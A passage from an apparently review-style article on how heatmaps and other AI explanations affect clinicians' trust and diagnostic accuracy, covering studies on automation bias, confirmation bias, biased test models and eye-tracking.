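The heatmaps failed to protect the radiologists even though the radiologists usually looked at them. They opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, often before looking at the AI's suggestion, but looked at the bar charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

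A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand around the area most likely to look abnormal, so they looked plausible but contained no trace of how a model reached its answer. A real heatmap might have marked the edge of the image or a label, and so revealed the error. The experiment therefore shows that a sensible-looking heatmap does not stop radiologists from following wrong advice, but it does not test whether a strange-looking one would.

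The study was also too small to detect a modest effect. Its 92 participants were split into seven groups of about 13, and each participant judged eight wrong suggestions, which gives about 105 relevant decisions per group. Even if these decisions were independent, two groups could differ by about 12 percentage points by chance.

The radiologists also made mistakes when they disagreed with the AI. When they departed from a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time, often because the suggestion had been right. To solve the problem, an explanation would therefore have to make them more sceptical of wrong suggestions without making them more sceptical of right ones.

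### Showing the heatmap before the diagnosis

If seeing the diagnosis influences clinicians so strongly, a tool could show the heatmap first and let them think before revealing the diagnosis. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used this order with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each participant received three examinations of the arm or hand, chosen at random from a set of 21. They judged every X-ray first without help and then with a heatmap. They then saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage.

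The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right about only 12 of the 21 clinical examinations. Nine examinations showed an abnormality, so a program that labelled every examination "normal" would have been right just as often. An AI this weak is useful for studying bad advice, because a participant who follows it blindly will make many mistakes.

The AI's feedback improved the students' accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong or when the X-ray showed an abnormality. Trust in the AI fell in both groups during the study, which was sensible given how poor the program was.

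Revealing the heatmap first shows whether people change their minds before they know the diagnosis. But everyone had already judged the X-ray once, and a second look can change a person's mind even without a heatmap. Without a diagnosis, the heatmap also doesn't show whether the areas the model used as evidence pointed to a fracture or to healthy bone, so some participants may have taken any bright patch as a sign of injury.

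### Heatmaps from deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether heatmaps expose a bad model. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States were given short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see an AI model's predictions with or without heatmaps. Some models were reasonably accurate, while others were deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older.

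Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added or removed.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the heatmap, clinicians regained about 2 of the 11 points they had lost with the biased models, a difference that was not significant. The harm from a biased model was much larger than the benefit from a good one. The trial had far more participants than the other experiments and, unlike the mammography experiment, included heatmaps from models with a known fault. Its result agrees with the dog-breed study, in which people who saw heatmaps did not clearly reject a faulty network.

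When the AI's advice was biased, the confidence interval for the heatmap's effect ran from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, so a moderate benefit is possible, but nothing close to full protection. The 2024 melanoma study is similarly inconclusive about harm. When its AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. The interval for that change ran from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the explanations may have had no effect or may have made clinicians noticeably easier to mislead.

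### From test cases to patients

These experiments show that an AI's answer strongly influences what clinicians decide. Heatmaps had a much smaller effect than the answer in both the brain-tumour study and the trial with biased models. The experiments don't show how much benefit or harm would follow in a hospital, partly because in some of them the researchers decided in advance how often the AI would be wrong.

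In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 27% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. Radiologists were right 78% of the time after correct suggestions and 28% of the time after wrong ones, which works out to an overall accuracy of about 64%. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had responded the same way, their accuracy would have been about 75%. They probably would have responded differently, though, because people who rarely see an AI fail may check it less carefully, which could make them more likely to miss each remaining error.

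The mix of patients was also artificial, since half of the lesions in both melanoma studies were melanomas, whereas most lesions that dermatologists see in practice are clearly benign. The dermatologists judged images of single lesions without patient histories, and they could not compare a suspicious mole with others on the same person. This information might help a clinician notice that the AI is wrong, whatever its heatmap looks like.

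The volunteers may not be typical either. Kraft and colleagues report that many sleep scorers declined to take part, mainly because they feared that AI would replace them or did not want to give away their expertise. The eight who agreed may have been more open to AI than those who declined. In the mammography experiment, more than half of the radiologists read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so specialists in breast imaging might be better at resisting wrong advice.

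None of the experiments followed patient outcomes, and answers scored as equally wrong in a reader study can have very different consequences in a clinic. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians chose between "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" and "nevus (leave in)", where a nevus is a mole. The researchers counted both nevus answers as the same diagnosis. A clinician who mistook a melanoma for a mole but wanted it removed therefore got the same score as one who would have left it in place, although only the first clinician's patient would have had the cancer removed and examined in a laboratory.

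## Experiments on confirmation bias

When a radiologist agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis, the AI may have misled them, or they may have made the same mistake before looking at its answer. If they had already made the mistake, a heatmap over the expected part of the X-ray can make them surer of it. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who described confirmation bias as a largely unintentional habit that affects both memory and the search for evidence. It is stronger when people are firmly committed to a belief, when the evidence is ambiguous, and when the evidence comes from a source they trust.

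### Three routes from a heatmap to a false belief

An inspection tool can feed confirmation bias in three ways:

- A radiologist trusts a model because its heatmap marks the place where they would have looked.
- A radiologist reads an ambiguous heatmap as support for their own diagnosis.
- An engineer has a first idea about how a model works and checks only examples that fit it.

Some researchers encourage users to trust a model when its heatmap highlights the expected area. Rainey and colleagues gave radiographers heatmaps so they could decide whether the AI had used the appropriate area of the X-ray. This check can catch a model that relies on the corner of the image, but not one that responds to the wrong property of the right area. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) warns that heatmaps can raise users' confidence even when the heatmaps misrepresent how the model works.

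An explanation can also distract people from what they are supposed to check. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment on AI recommendations for shift plans, with explanations that were not heatmaps. Participants looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. The paper suggests that they took the explanation as reassurance instead of evaluating it. But they did not accept more recommendations with explanations than without them.

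Heatmaps are often ambiguous enough for people to read their own diagnosis into them. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, radiologists described the areas that an AI had marked as relevant on lung scans. They agreed on the main label for only 12% of the areas. This shows that experts can interpret the same marked area differently, but not that each expert chose the interpretation that suited their diagnosis.

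Experts sometimes criticize a vague heatmap rather than interpret it in the model's favor. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed a model for diagnosing a muscle disease and complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Five fully distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

The bird-classifier participant who looked for more colourful birds was checking selectively. There is some evidence that clinicians do the same with patients. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 13% of psychiatrists looked mainly for information that supported their first diagnosis, and those who did were more likely to reach a wrong one. The before-and-after experiments described below can't show how common selective checking is among people who inspect models, because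 the researchers chose the cases.

### Why a sensible heatmap is weak evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a heatmap should change someone's mind. If $E$ is what the heatmap shows, then

$$P(\text{sound} \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound})}{P(E \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(E \mid \text{faulty})\,P(\text{faulty})}$$

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is sound. A sound model produces a sensible-looking heatmap 90% of the time and a faulty one 80% of the time, because its fault affects only some X-rays. After one sensible heatmap, the probability that the model is sound is

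$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

The radiologist should therefore be only about 2 percentage points more confident than before. A faulty model would usually produce such a heatmap too, and people who forget this and consider only how well the heatmap fits a sound model can easily overestimate its value.

A heatmap that marks a hospital tag can be far more informative. If this happens 2% of the time with sound models and 30% of the time with faulty ones, one such heatmap lowers the probability to

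$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 0.21$$

The two percentages for faulty models add up to more than 100% because a heatmap can mark both the lung and the tag. A radiologist who notices only the lung in such a heatmap becomes slightly more confident in the model, even though the tag should have made them much less confident.

False alarms weaken the evidence from a marked tag. If heatmaps from sound models also marked the tag 15% of the time, one such heatmap would lower the probability that the model is sound only to about 67%. At 30%, the probability would stay at 80%. In the planted-fault tests, heatmaps from networks that ignored a tag sometimes resembled those from networks that relied on it, so the false-alarm rate may be high. A radiologist who sees a marked tag should therefore have someone remove the tag from the image and rerun the model before rejecting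 it.

People can also go wrong by ignoring the starting probability, a tendency called base rate neglect, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) discusses. After one marked tag, someone who treated sound and faulty models as equally common would put the probability at 6% instead of 21%.

Looking at more heatmaps helps only if some of them would look different if the model were faulty. Ten sensible heatmaps would raise the probability that the model is sound from 80% to about 93% if each were independent evidence. But if the radiologist opens only X-rays without a tag, and a faulty model's heatmaps look sensible on these just as often as a sound model's, the probability stays at 80% however many they open.

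### Separating the two biases

Confirmation bias and automation bias can both lead to a wrong diagnosis, but they predict different responses when a person and an AI disagree.

| First judgement | AI's advice | With confirmation bias | With automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the wrong answer | Switches to the right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the right answer | Switches to the wrong answer |
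| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Keeps it and feels surer | Keeps it |

Automation bias can also cause a missed diagnosis when the AI marks nothing. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical radiologist whose tool marks suspicious areas with heatmaps. The radiologist sees no marks on a mammogram, signs it off without looking closely, and misses a small tumour.

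Researchers have to record what people think before they see the advice in order to tell the biases apart. Rainey and colleagues did this in a radiography experiment with heatmaps, but participants saw the heatmaps before they had an AI diagnosis to agree or disagree with. Most other before-and-after experiments have used advice alone or attributions for tabular data.

### Changing one's mind

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The participants were not experts in student support. They made a choice, saw the AI's answer and then chose again. About a quarter saw no explanation, and the others saw attributions as a bar chart, text or red and green highlighting on the student's record.

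The highlighting was the closest to a heatmap, although it covered a table. The researchers had decided the AI's answers in advance and calculated the highlighting to fit them, so it did not reflect a real model.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They kept a wrong answer in about half of the cases where the AI could have corrected it, as confirmation bias predicts, and gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong, as automation bias predicts. But an unbiased person who couldn't tell which answer was right would also make both mistakes.

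These participants' reluctance to switch to the AI's answer barely lowered their accuracy, which rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. Copying the AI every time would have given them about 73%. Text explanations persuaded people without experience of AI, but did not help them choose when to switch. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants took about half as long over their second choice when the AI agreed with their first. The researchers also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown it did not follow it. They tested this only when the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, and they admit that they hid the instruction too well. The decision times are therefore better evidence that people examine an explanation less closely when they like the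 answer. In the 2025 study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists likewise looked at fewer points in the image when they agreed with the AI.

Skipping the explanation when a model gives the expected answer saves time, but it makes a faulty model harder to discover. If a model bases the expected diagnosis on a hospital tag in the image, the heatmap may highlight the tag, but a radiologist who agrees with the diagnosis may see no reason to study the heatmap.

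Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested spoken advice without heatmaps. Their 81 participants, also laypeople, read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and heard a recommendation that the researchers had written. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the advice contradicted it and in 1.2% of trials where the advice confirmed it. Whether the voice sounded human-like or mechanical made no difference.

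The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, but an unbiased person would also change their mind mainly when someone disagreed. Their finding about confidence is more relevant. Confidence rose when the AI agreed and barely changed when it disagreed, although disagreement should usually make people less sure. However, some participants had already switched to the AI's answer, so they may have been rating their confidence in a different diagnosis. The researchers did not score whether the diagnoses were correct, so the experiment can't show whether people ignored good advice or followed bad advice.

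### Pathologists who made the same mistake as the AI

Rosbach and colleagues studied cases in which experts and an AI were wrong in the same direction. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The program could mark the cells it had detected with coloured dots, and it showed one typical tumour cell and one typical non-tumour cell. The dots showed which cells the AI had counted, but not why it had classified them that way, so they were not an attribution heatmap.

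The researchers selected cases in which the expert was more than 5 percentage points off both before and after seeing the advice. They then modelled the final estimate $F$ as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate $I$ and the AI's advice $A$:

$$F = c + w_I I + w_A A$$

| Gap between the expert and the AI | Cases | Weight of first estimate | Weight of AI's advice | Confidence (1–5) |
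|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 points, both wrong in the same direction | 78 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points | 139 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

Experts gave the AI's estimate more weight and felt more confident when it was close to their own mistaken estimate. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation, a term from a study of doctors assessing ear infections. Almost none of those doctors changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI agreed with it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

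The weights for the pathologists are less certain than they look. When an expert's estimate and the AI's are nearly the same, it is hard to determine from the model which one the expert followed. In the first group, the researchers also kept only cases where the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the AI's, which favours final estimates close to the AI's. They did not apply this filter to the second group.

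A ten-second countdown put the experts under time pressure for half of the images, which the researchers expected to worsen confirmation bias. Without the countdown, each additional point of difference between an expert's first estimate and the AI's went with a final estimate 0.65 points further from the AI's. With the countdown, this figure fell to 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, possibly because hurried experts deferred to the AI regardless of their first estimates.

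A simpler explanation is that the experts moved further towards the AI in general. Someone who always moved 35% of the way would produce a figure of 0.65, and someone who always moved 44% would produce 0.56, even if neither favoured advice that agreed with them. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed weighting could produce such a link. They also found that participants relied more on the AI under time pressure.

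In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) used the same experiment to look for automation bias. They counted how often experts moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, the share of tumour cells needed for a type of DNA sequencing. This happened in only 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI. In 29 of these, the expert corrected a mistake, and in the other 38 they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

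The researchers divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%. But this mistake was impossible in many of the 560 estimates, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate among experts who were right and then received wrong advice must therefore be higher. Some of the 67 changes might also have happened without the AI, since the experts were judging the images for a second time.

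The advice still made the estimates more accurate on average. Without the countdown, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. An AI can therefore reduce the average error while moving more estimates to the wrong side of a threshold than to the right side.

Experience may make people less likely to over-rely on AI but more prone to confirmation bias. In the same data, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that more experienced experts relied less on the AI. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) tested how mental health professionals and psychology students responded to AI advice. Participants trusted and accepted the advice more readily when it matched their own diagnosis, and those who reported more expertise were more sceptical when it didn't. This scepticism helps when the AI is wrong, but it can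 also lead an expert to ignore a correct warning.

### Explanations that change beliefs

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured how attributions change people's beliefs about the world. They asked 153 property experts how much a flat's location, a balcony and the local share of Green voters added to or subtracted from its price per square metre. The experts then estimated the prices of eight flats, some with only an AI's predictions and some with SHAP values as well, and stated their beliefs again. The SHAP values appeared as numbers in euros, not as a heatmap.

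Experts who saw only predictions changed their beliefs by an average of €165, about as much as those who had no AI. Those who also saw SHAP values changed theirs by €299. The table shows how strongly their later beliefs followed the SHAP values, where 0 means no influence and 1 means that beliefs rose by a euro for every extra euro in the SHAP value. An explanation counted as confirming a belief if the feature raised the price in both or lowered it in both.

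| Confidence in first belief | Explanation contradicted it | Explanation confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| All experts' beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Explanations that confirmed experts' beliefs had about the same influence whether or not the experts were confident, but confident experts largely discounted explanations that contradicted their beliefs. For beliefs held with low confidence, the difference in influence between confirming and contradicting explanations was not statistically significant.

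Bauer and colleagues argue that someone following Bayes' rule would give expected and surprising explanations the same weight. This is true if they already know how reliable the AI is, but someone who doesn't know can reasonably take a surprising explanation as a sign that the AI is wrong. For example, an explanation in which a balcony lowers the price gives a property expert some reason to doubt the AI. Giving surprising explanations less weight may therefore be partly good judgement.

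The experts also applied what they had learned from the AI's explanations to a city where it might not hold. The explanations concerned Frankfurt and Cologne, where a high share of Green voters was associated with higher prices. The experts later priced a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market. In districts with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations gave an average price of €3,140, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. Overall, their estimates were neither more nor less accurate than the other group's.

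In a second experiment, explanations did make decisions worse. Bauer and colleagues had 607 laypeople decide whether to invest money with strangers, who could repay them or keep the money. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower and an AI's prediction, and some also saw LIME attributions as coloured bars. Many already distrusted very competitive borrowers, and the bars supported this belief by showing that competitiveness counted against repayment.

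When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people who saw explanations rejected its advice 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only predictions. The explanation group made the right decision in 53.5% of these cases, against 78.9% for the prediction-only group. People with explanations rejected usually correct advice because one part of the explanation matched what they already believed, as confirmation bias predicts. Across all borrowers, they made the right decision 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the prediction-only group. The gap remained after the researchers took the AI away, with the two groups making the right decision 56.5% and 62.7% of the time.

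## Ratings, comprehension and use in hospitals

Many researchers evaluate heatmaps by asking people to rate, for example on a scale from 1 to 5, how clear a heatmap is or how much they trust the model behind it. Ratings are quick to collect, require no reference diagnosis and can show whether people would be willing to use a tool. But people may like a heatmap that is unfaithful or that leads them to worse decisions.

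Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used ratings alongside technical tests. To get cleaner heatmaps from the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, they changed how the network was trained rather than the attribution method. They trained it on images with small alterations designed to fool it, which concentrates the attributions on fewer pixels. They also added a filter that blurs its internal feature maps, which makes the heatmaps more stable. Sixty-five participants rated the resulting heatmaps as more sufficient and more trustworthy.

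The network behind these heatmaps was less accurate than an ordinary one. On one collection of photographs, the ordinary network got 96.3% right and the new one 66.6%. On two other collections, the difference was about 10 points. Training a network to resist tampered images usually makes it less accurate on normal ones, so some loss was to be expected. Bhusal and colleagues report that the heatmaps remained about as faithful as before, but users cannot tell from a clean heatmap that the network gets about a third of the photographs in the first collection wrong.

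Expert ratings have a similar limitation. In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (2026), specialists rated heatmaps of retinal scans for clinical plausibility, not for faithfulness to the model. They gave the highest ratings to TRAST, a method the paper introduced.

### A review of 51 studies

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) gathered studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 5,687 unique records, of which 51 met their criteria. They rejected 192 papers after reading the full text, 90 of them because no healthcare professional had evaluated the explanations.

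Attributions were by far the most common kind of explanation, appearing in 37 of the 51 studies. Grad-CAM alone appeared in 20. The median study had 10 clinicians. In 21 studies, clinicians only inspected the explanations or answered questionnaires about them, so their results cannot show whether the explanations changed anyone's diagnosis.

The reviewers rated 8 studies as having a low risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 31 a high risk. (These add up to 52, so the reviewers seem to have counted one study twice.) They scored each study on five criteria for its type of design, then adjusted the rating for size. A study with fewer than 10 clinicians always counted as high risk, and one with 10 to 19 could not count as low risk.

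Ud Din and colleagues call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary. The rule also confuses bias with poor generalizability. If nine radiologists each read hundreds of X-rays with and without heatmaps, the study could be unbiased, but its results might not generalize to other radiologists. Conversely, the largest study in the low-risk group had 118 participants who were not medical experts. The review wrongly counts them among its 861 clinicians, so the correct total is 743.

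The table shows the results of the studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

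Safety here refers to whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Clinicians nearly always found explanations useful, but only two of the six studies that tested safety found an improvement. Both used specially designed procedures instead of just adding a heatmap to the AI's answer.

In one of the two negative studies, 10 clinicians preferred SHAP to the other explanations in 58% of cases, a positive result for preference. But they followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time, and according to the review they did so even when the AI had been deliberately made to give wrong predictions.

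### What the counts conceal

The studies differed too much in their tasks and measures for Ud Din and colleagues to combine them statistically, so they described the results in words and counted how many studies pointed in each direction. This method, called vote counting, gives a study of four radiologists the same weight as a survey of 97 clinicians, and a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one.

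It also gives very uncertain estimates when there are few studies. With two positive results out of six, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar studies that would find a benefit runs from 4% to 78%. The safety results are therefore a reason for concern, but they can't establish how often explanations make clinicians more likely to accept mistakes.

"Positive" also means different things in different rows. For preference, it means clinicians had a clear favourite, which they could have even if every explanation was poor. For trust, it means trust or confidence rose, whether or not the increase was justified.

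The row for diagnostic decisions is probably too favourable to explanations. The review cites the brain-tumour study as a positive result, although almost all of the neurosurgeons' improvement came from the AI's answer, not the heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the review. Any other study that did not test the AI's answer alone would cause the same problem.

Low ratings can be just as hard to interpret. In one study of prostate scans, 10 radiologists rated attribution heatmaps poorly for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. The model or the attribution methods could be at fault, and the ratings don't show which.

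Studies beyond medical imaging also rely on self-reports. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of healthcare workers using AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 did so by asking people about it. Fifty-three studies included explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported that these features helped, and 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or led people to rely too much on the AI, so at least seven must have reported both benefits and harms.

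### Heatmaps in working hospitals

Only four of the 51 studies evaluated explanations in hospitals with real patients, or in similar conditions. Ud Din and colleagues emphasize one from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They say that 45 emergency physicians saw Grad-CAM heatmaps on chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses.

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes an AI installed in two emergency departments in Southern California. The AI coloured each pixel of an X-ray by the probability of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air) at that point. This overlay was the model's output, showing where it had found signs of pneumonia. It was not an attribution, which would show which parts of the image led the model to that conclusion.

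Over a month in spring 2020, research assistants questioned the 45 physicians remotely about 202 X-rays. Nearly nine in ten answers agreed that the overlay was easy to use. In 41 answers (20%), the physician said that it had contributed to a medical decision. Physicians could name several kinds of decision, and the most common were these:

- the treatment plan (12 answers);
- diagnostic tests (11 answers);
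- how long the patient stayed in the department (11 answers);
- the final diagnosis (6 answers).

Some physicians said the overlay had drawn their attention to faint signs they had missed. Several had ordered a COVID-19 test because of it, and some of those tests came back positive.

The physicians reported that the AI had influenced them, including on a few diagnoses. But Carlile and colleagues did not record diagnoses before and after the physicians saw the overlay. They also had no comparison group without it, so the study can't show whether diagnoses changed, let alone improved. Physicians could also decline to answer, so enthusiasts or critics may have been overrepresented.

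The 20% figure is difficult to judge. If a physician and the AI agree on most X-rays, the AI has few chances to influence a decision, however good it is. The AI was also only moderately accurate. In earlier tests, it detected 82.8% of abnormal X-rays and correctly cleared 72.6% of normal ones.

In another of the four studies, diagnoses did become significantly more accurate, according to Ud Din and colleagues' review. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps at three centres. The AI graded narrowing of the carotid arteries, which supply the brain, from ultrasound videos. The review doesn't say how much of the gain in accuracy came from the heatmaps and how much from the AI's grades.

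The results of these two studies don't conflict, because the study in California never measured accuracy. The review nevertheless contrasts them and suggests that the clinical setting and the design of the explanation account for the difference. In a third study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful in about three-quarters of cases, again a rating. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over a long period, so it isn't known whether they learn when to doubt a heatmap or gradually stop looking at it.

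### Feeling that one understands

To find out whether people understand an explanation, researchers can ask them or test them. The two methods may give different results.

*Translating the machine* (Wysocki, Mak and colleagues, 2025) studied how clinicians interpret an AI system that looks for eye damage caused by cancer drugs in optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. A single investigator interviewed 27 clinicians, introduced them to the basic ideas of AI and asked them to rate the system's outputs in realistic scenarios.

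Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians' comprehension varied considerably among six types of output, and that they often thought they understood more than they did. The review describes the participants as ophthalmologists, but only 10 were ophthalmic specialists. Another 10 were ophthalmic practitioners and 7 were oncologists. The oncologists would have less experience of retinal scans, so some of the overconfidence could come from unfamiliarity with the scans. All the groups said they knew too little about working with AI and wanted more training.

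The review also says that self-reports systematically overestimate comprehension and clinical benefit. Its evidence is the 27 interviews and an eye-tracking experiment, which measured where people looked, not what they understood. The data scientists in the income study by Kaur and colleagues are further evidence that people can confidently misread charts, but there is too little research on clinicians to say how large the overestimate usually is.

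### Where physicians look when the advice is unsafe

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in a simulated intensive care room. Nineteen physicians wore glasses that recorded their gaze. They examined a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses and could revise their own. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made some unsafe.

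Four explanations appeared beside each recommendation: examples from the training data, the importance of each feature, estimated mortality and a score for comparing treatments. None was a heatmap over an image, although the review calls them saliency explanations.

Physicians looked at the AI screen as a whole more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), compared with 704 for safe advice. The recommendation itself accounted for almost all of the increase. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, with overlapping confidence intervals. A clearer increase might be expected if explanations help physicians to catch bad advice.

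Going from 75 to 94 is still an increase of about 25%, and the researchers calculated that they had too few participants to detect a difference reliably. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that physicians turned to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, but it doesn't prove that they ignored them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports the same pattern in a similar simulation. Physicians stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, though they didn't stop every unsafe one, and they paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

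Physicians may be able to recognise dangerous advice without an explanation. In the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians' final doses of the blood-pressure drug differed from the AI's advice by an average of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute when the advice was safe and 0.30 when it was unsafe. Anyone who knows the normal dose can see that a recommendation is far too high or low. An explanation would matter more for an error that looks reasonable, such as a slightly wrong dose or a missed shadow on an X-ray.

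The physicians' ratings of usefulness did not match where they looked. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall but gave the training examples only 1.4. Yet relative to the space each explanation took up, the training examples drew the most attention of the four, about six times what chance would predict, and feature importance drew the least, about three times. The mismatch means that a developer cannot assume physicians use the explanation they rate most highly. It doesn't show that the training examples were useful, since people also stare at things that confuse them.

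*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for chest X-rays, finding that explanations readers can verify support going back to the original image to check what the AI had told them. Eye-tracking can show whether users do this, but the paper argues that ratings and final decisions cannot. The results may differ partly because a physician reading an explanation of a drug dose has no image to check.

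### Better understanding, less trust

Understanding a model better can make people trust it less, although developers often hope for the opposite. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, clearer charts lowered people's trust in biased models. The 818 participants saw a model's decisions about loan applications, explained by one of five tools: SHAP, LIME, ELI5, Anchors or Ceteris-Paribus Profiles. These tools show the same kind of information in different ways. For example, SHAP and LIME draw bars, ELI5 prints a table and Anchors gives if-then rules.

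The researchers tested comprehension with questions that had right answers, such as whether the model would approve a loan and which feature mattered most. They also asked whether the model used potentially discriminatory factors and whether it was fair. To measure trust, they asked participants how much they would trust the model to decide on a loan for themselves or others, and whether they thought it was accurate.

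Statistical analysis indicated that trust fell largely because people who understood the model better noticed more of its bias. The researchers then changed the displays to test whether this relationship was causal. Explicitly showing the size of each feature's effect, for instance, helped people understand the model and detect its bias.

They also compared two ways of raising trust. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing the display so that people perceived less bias, while the model stayed the same, raised it by 0.19. If trust scores follow a bell curve, about 67% of people who saw the fairer model would trust it more than the average person who saw the biased one. For the altered display, the figure would be about 58%. A bank that chose its display by trust scores alone could therefore choose the one that best concealed the discrimination.

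These effects are modest, and the participants were laypeople looking at loan data. One of the trust questions was also about computer models in general, not the one on the screen. But the argument applies equally to a radiologist. If a model relies on a hospital tag, a heatmap that makes this obvious should lower the radiologist's trust, and in the review's table that would count as a negative result.

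A high trust score is the wrong target because it doesn't distinguish trust in correct answers from trust in wrong ones. Suppose an AI decides whether X-rays show pneumonia and is right 80% of the time. Radiologists use it with one of two displays, and whenever they reject its answer, they give the opposite answer.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI when it is right | 95% | 90% |
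| Follow the AI when it is wrong | 95% | 40% |
| Follow the AI overall | 95% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy | 77% | 84% |

Radiologists follow the AI more often with display A than with display B and would probably report more trust in the AI, but they make more mistakes. With display B, they reject a few more of the AI's correct answers and far more of its wrong ones.

Reducing radiologists' overall trust in the AI would not help either, because they would then reject more of its correct answers. Trust, like accuracy, has to be measured separately for cases when the AI is wrong.

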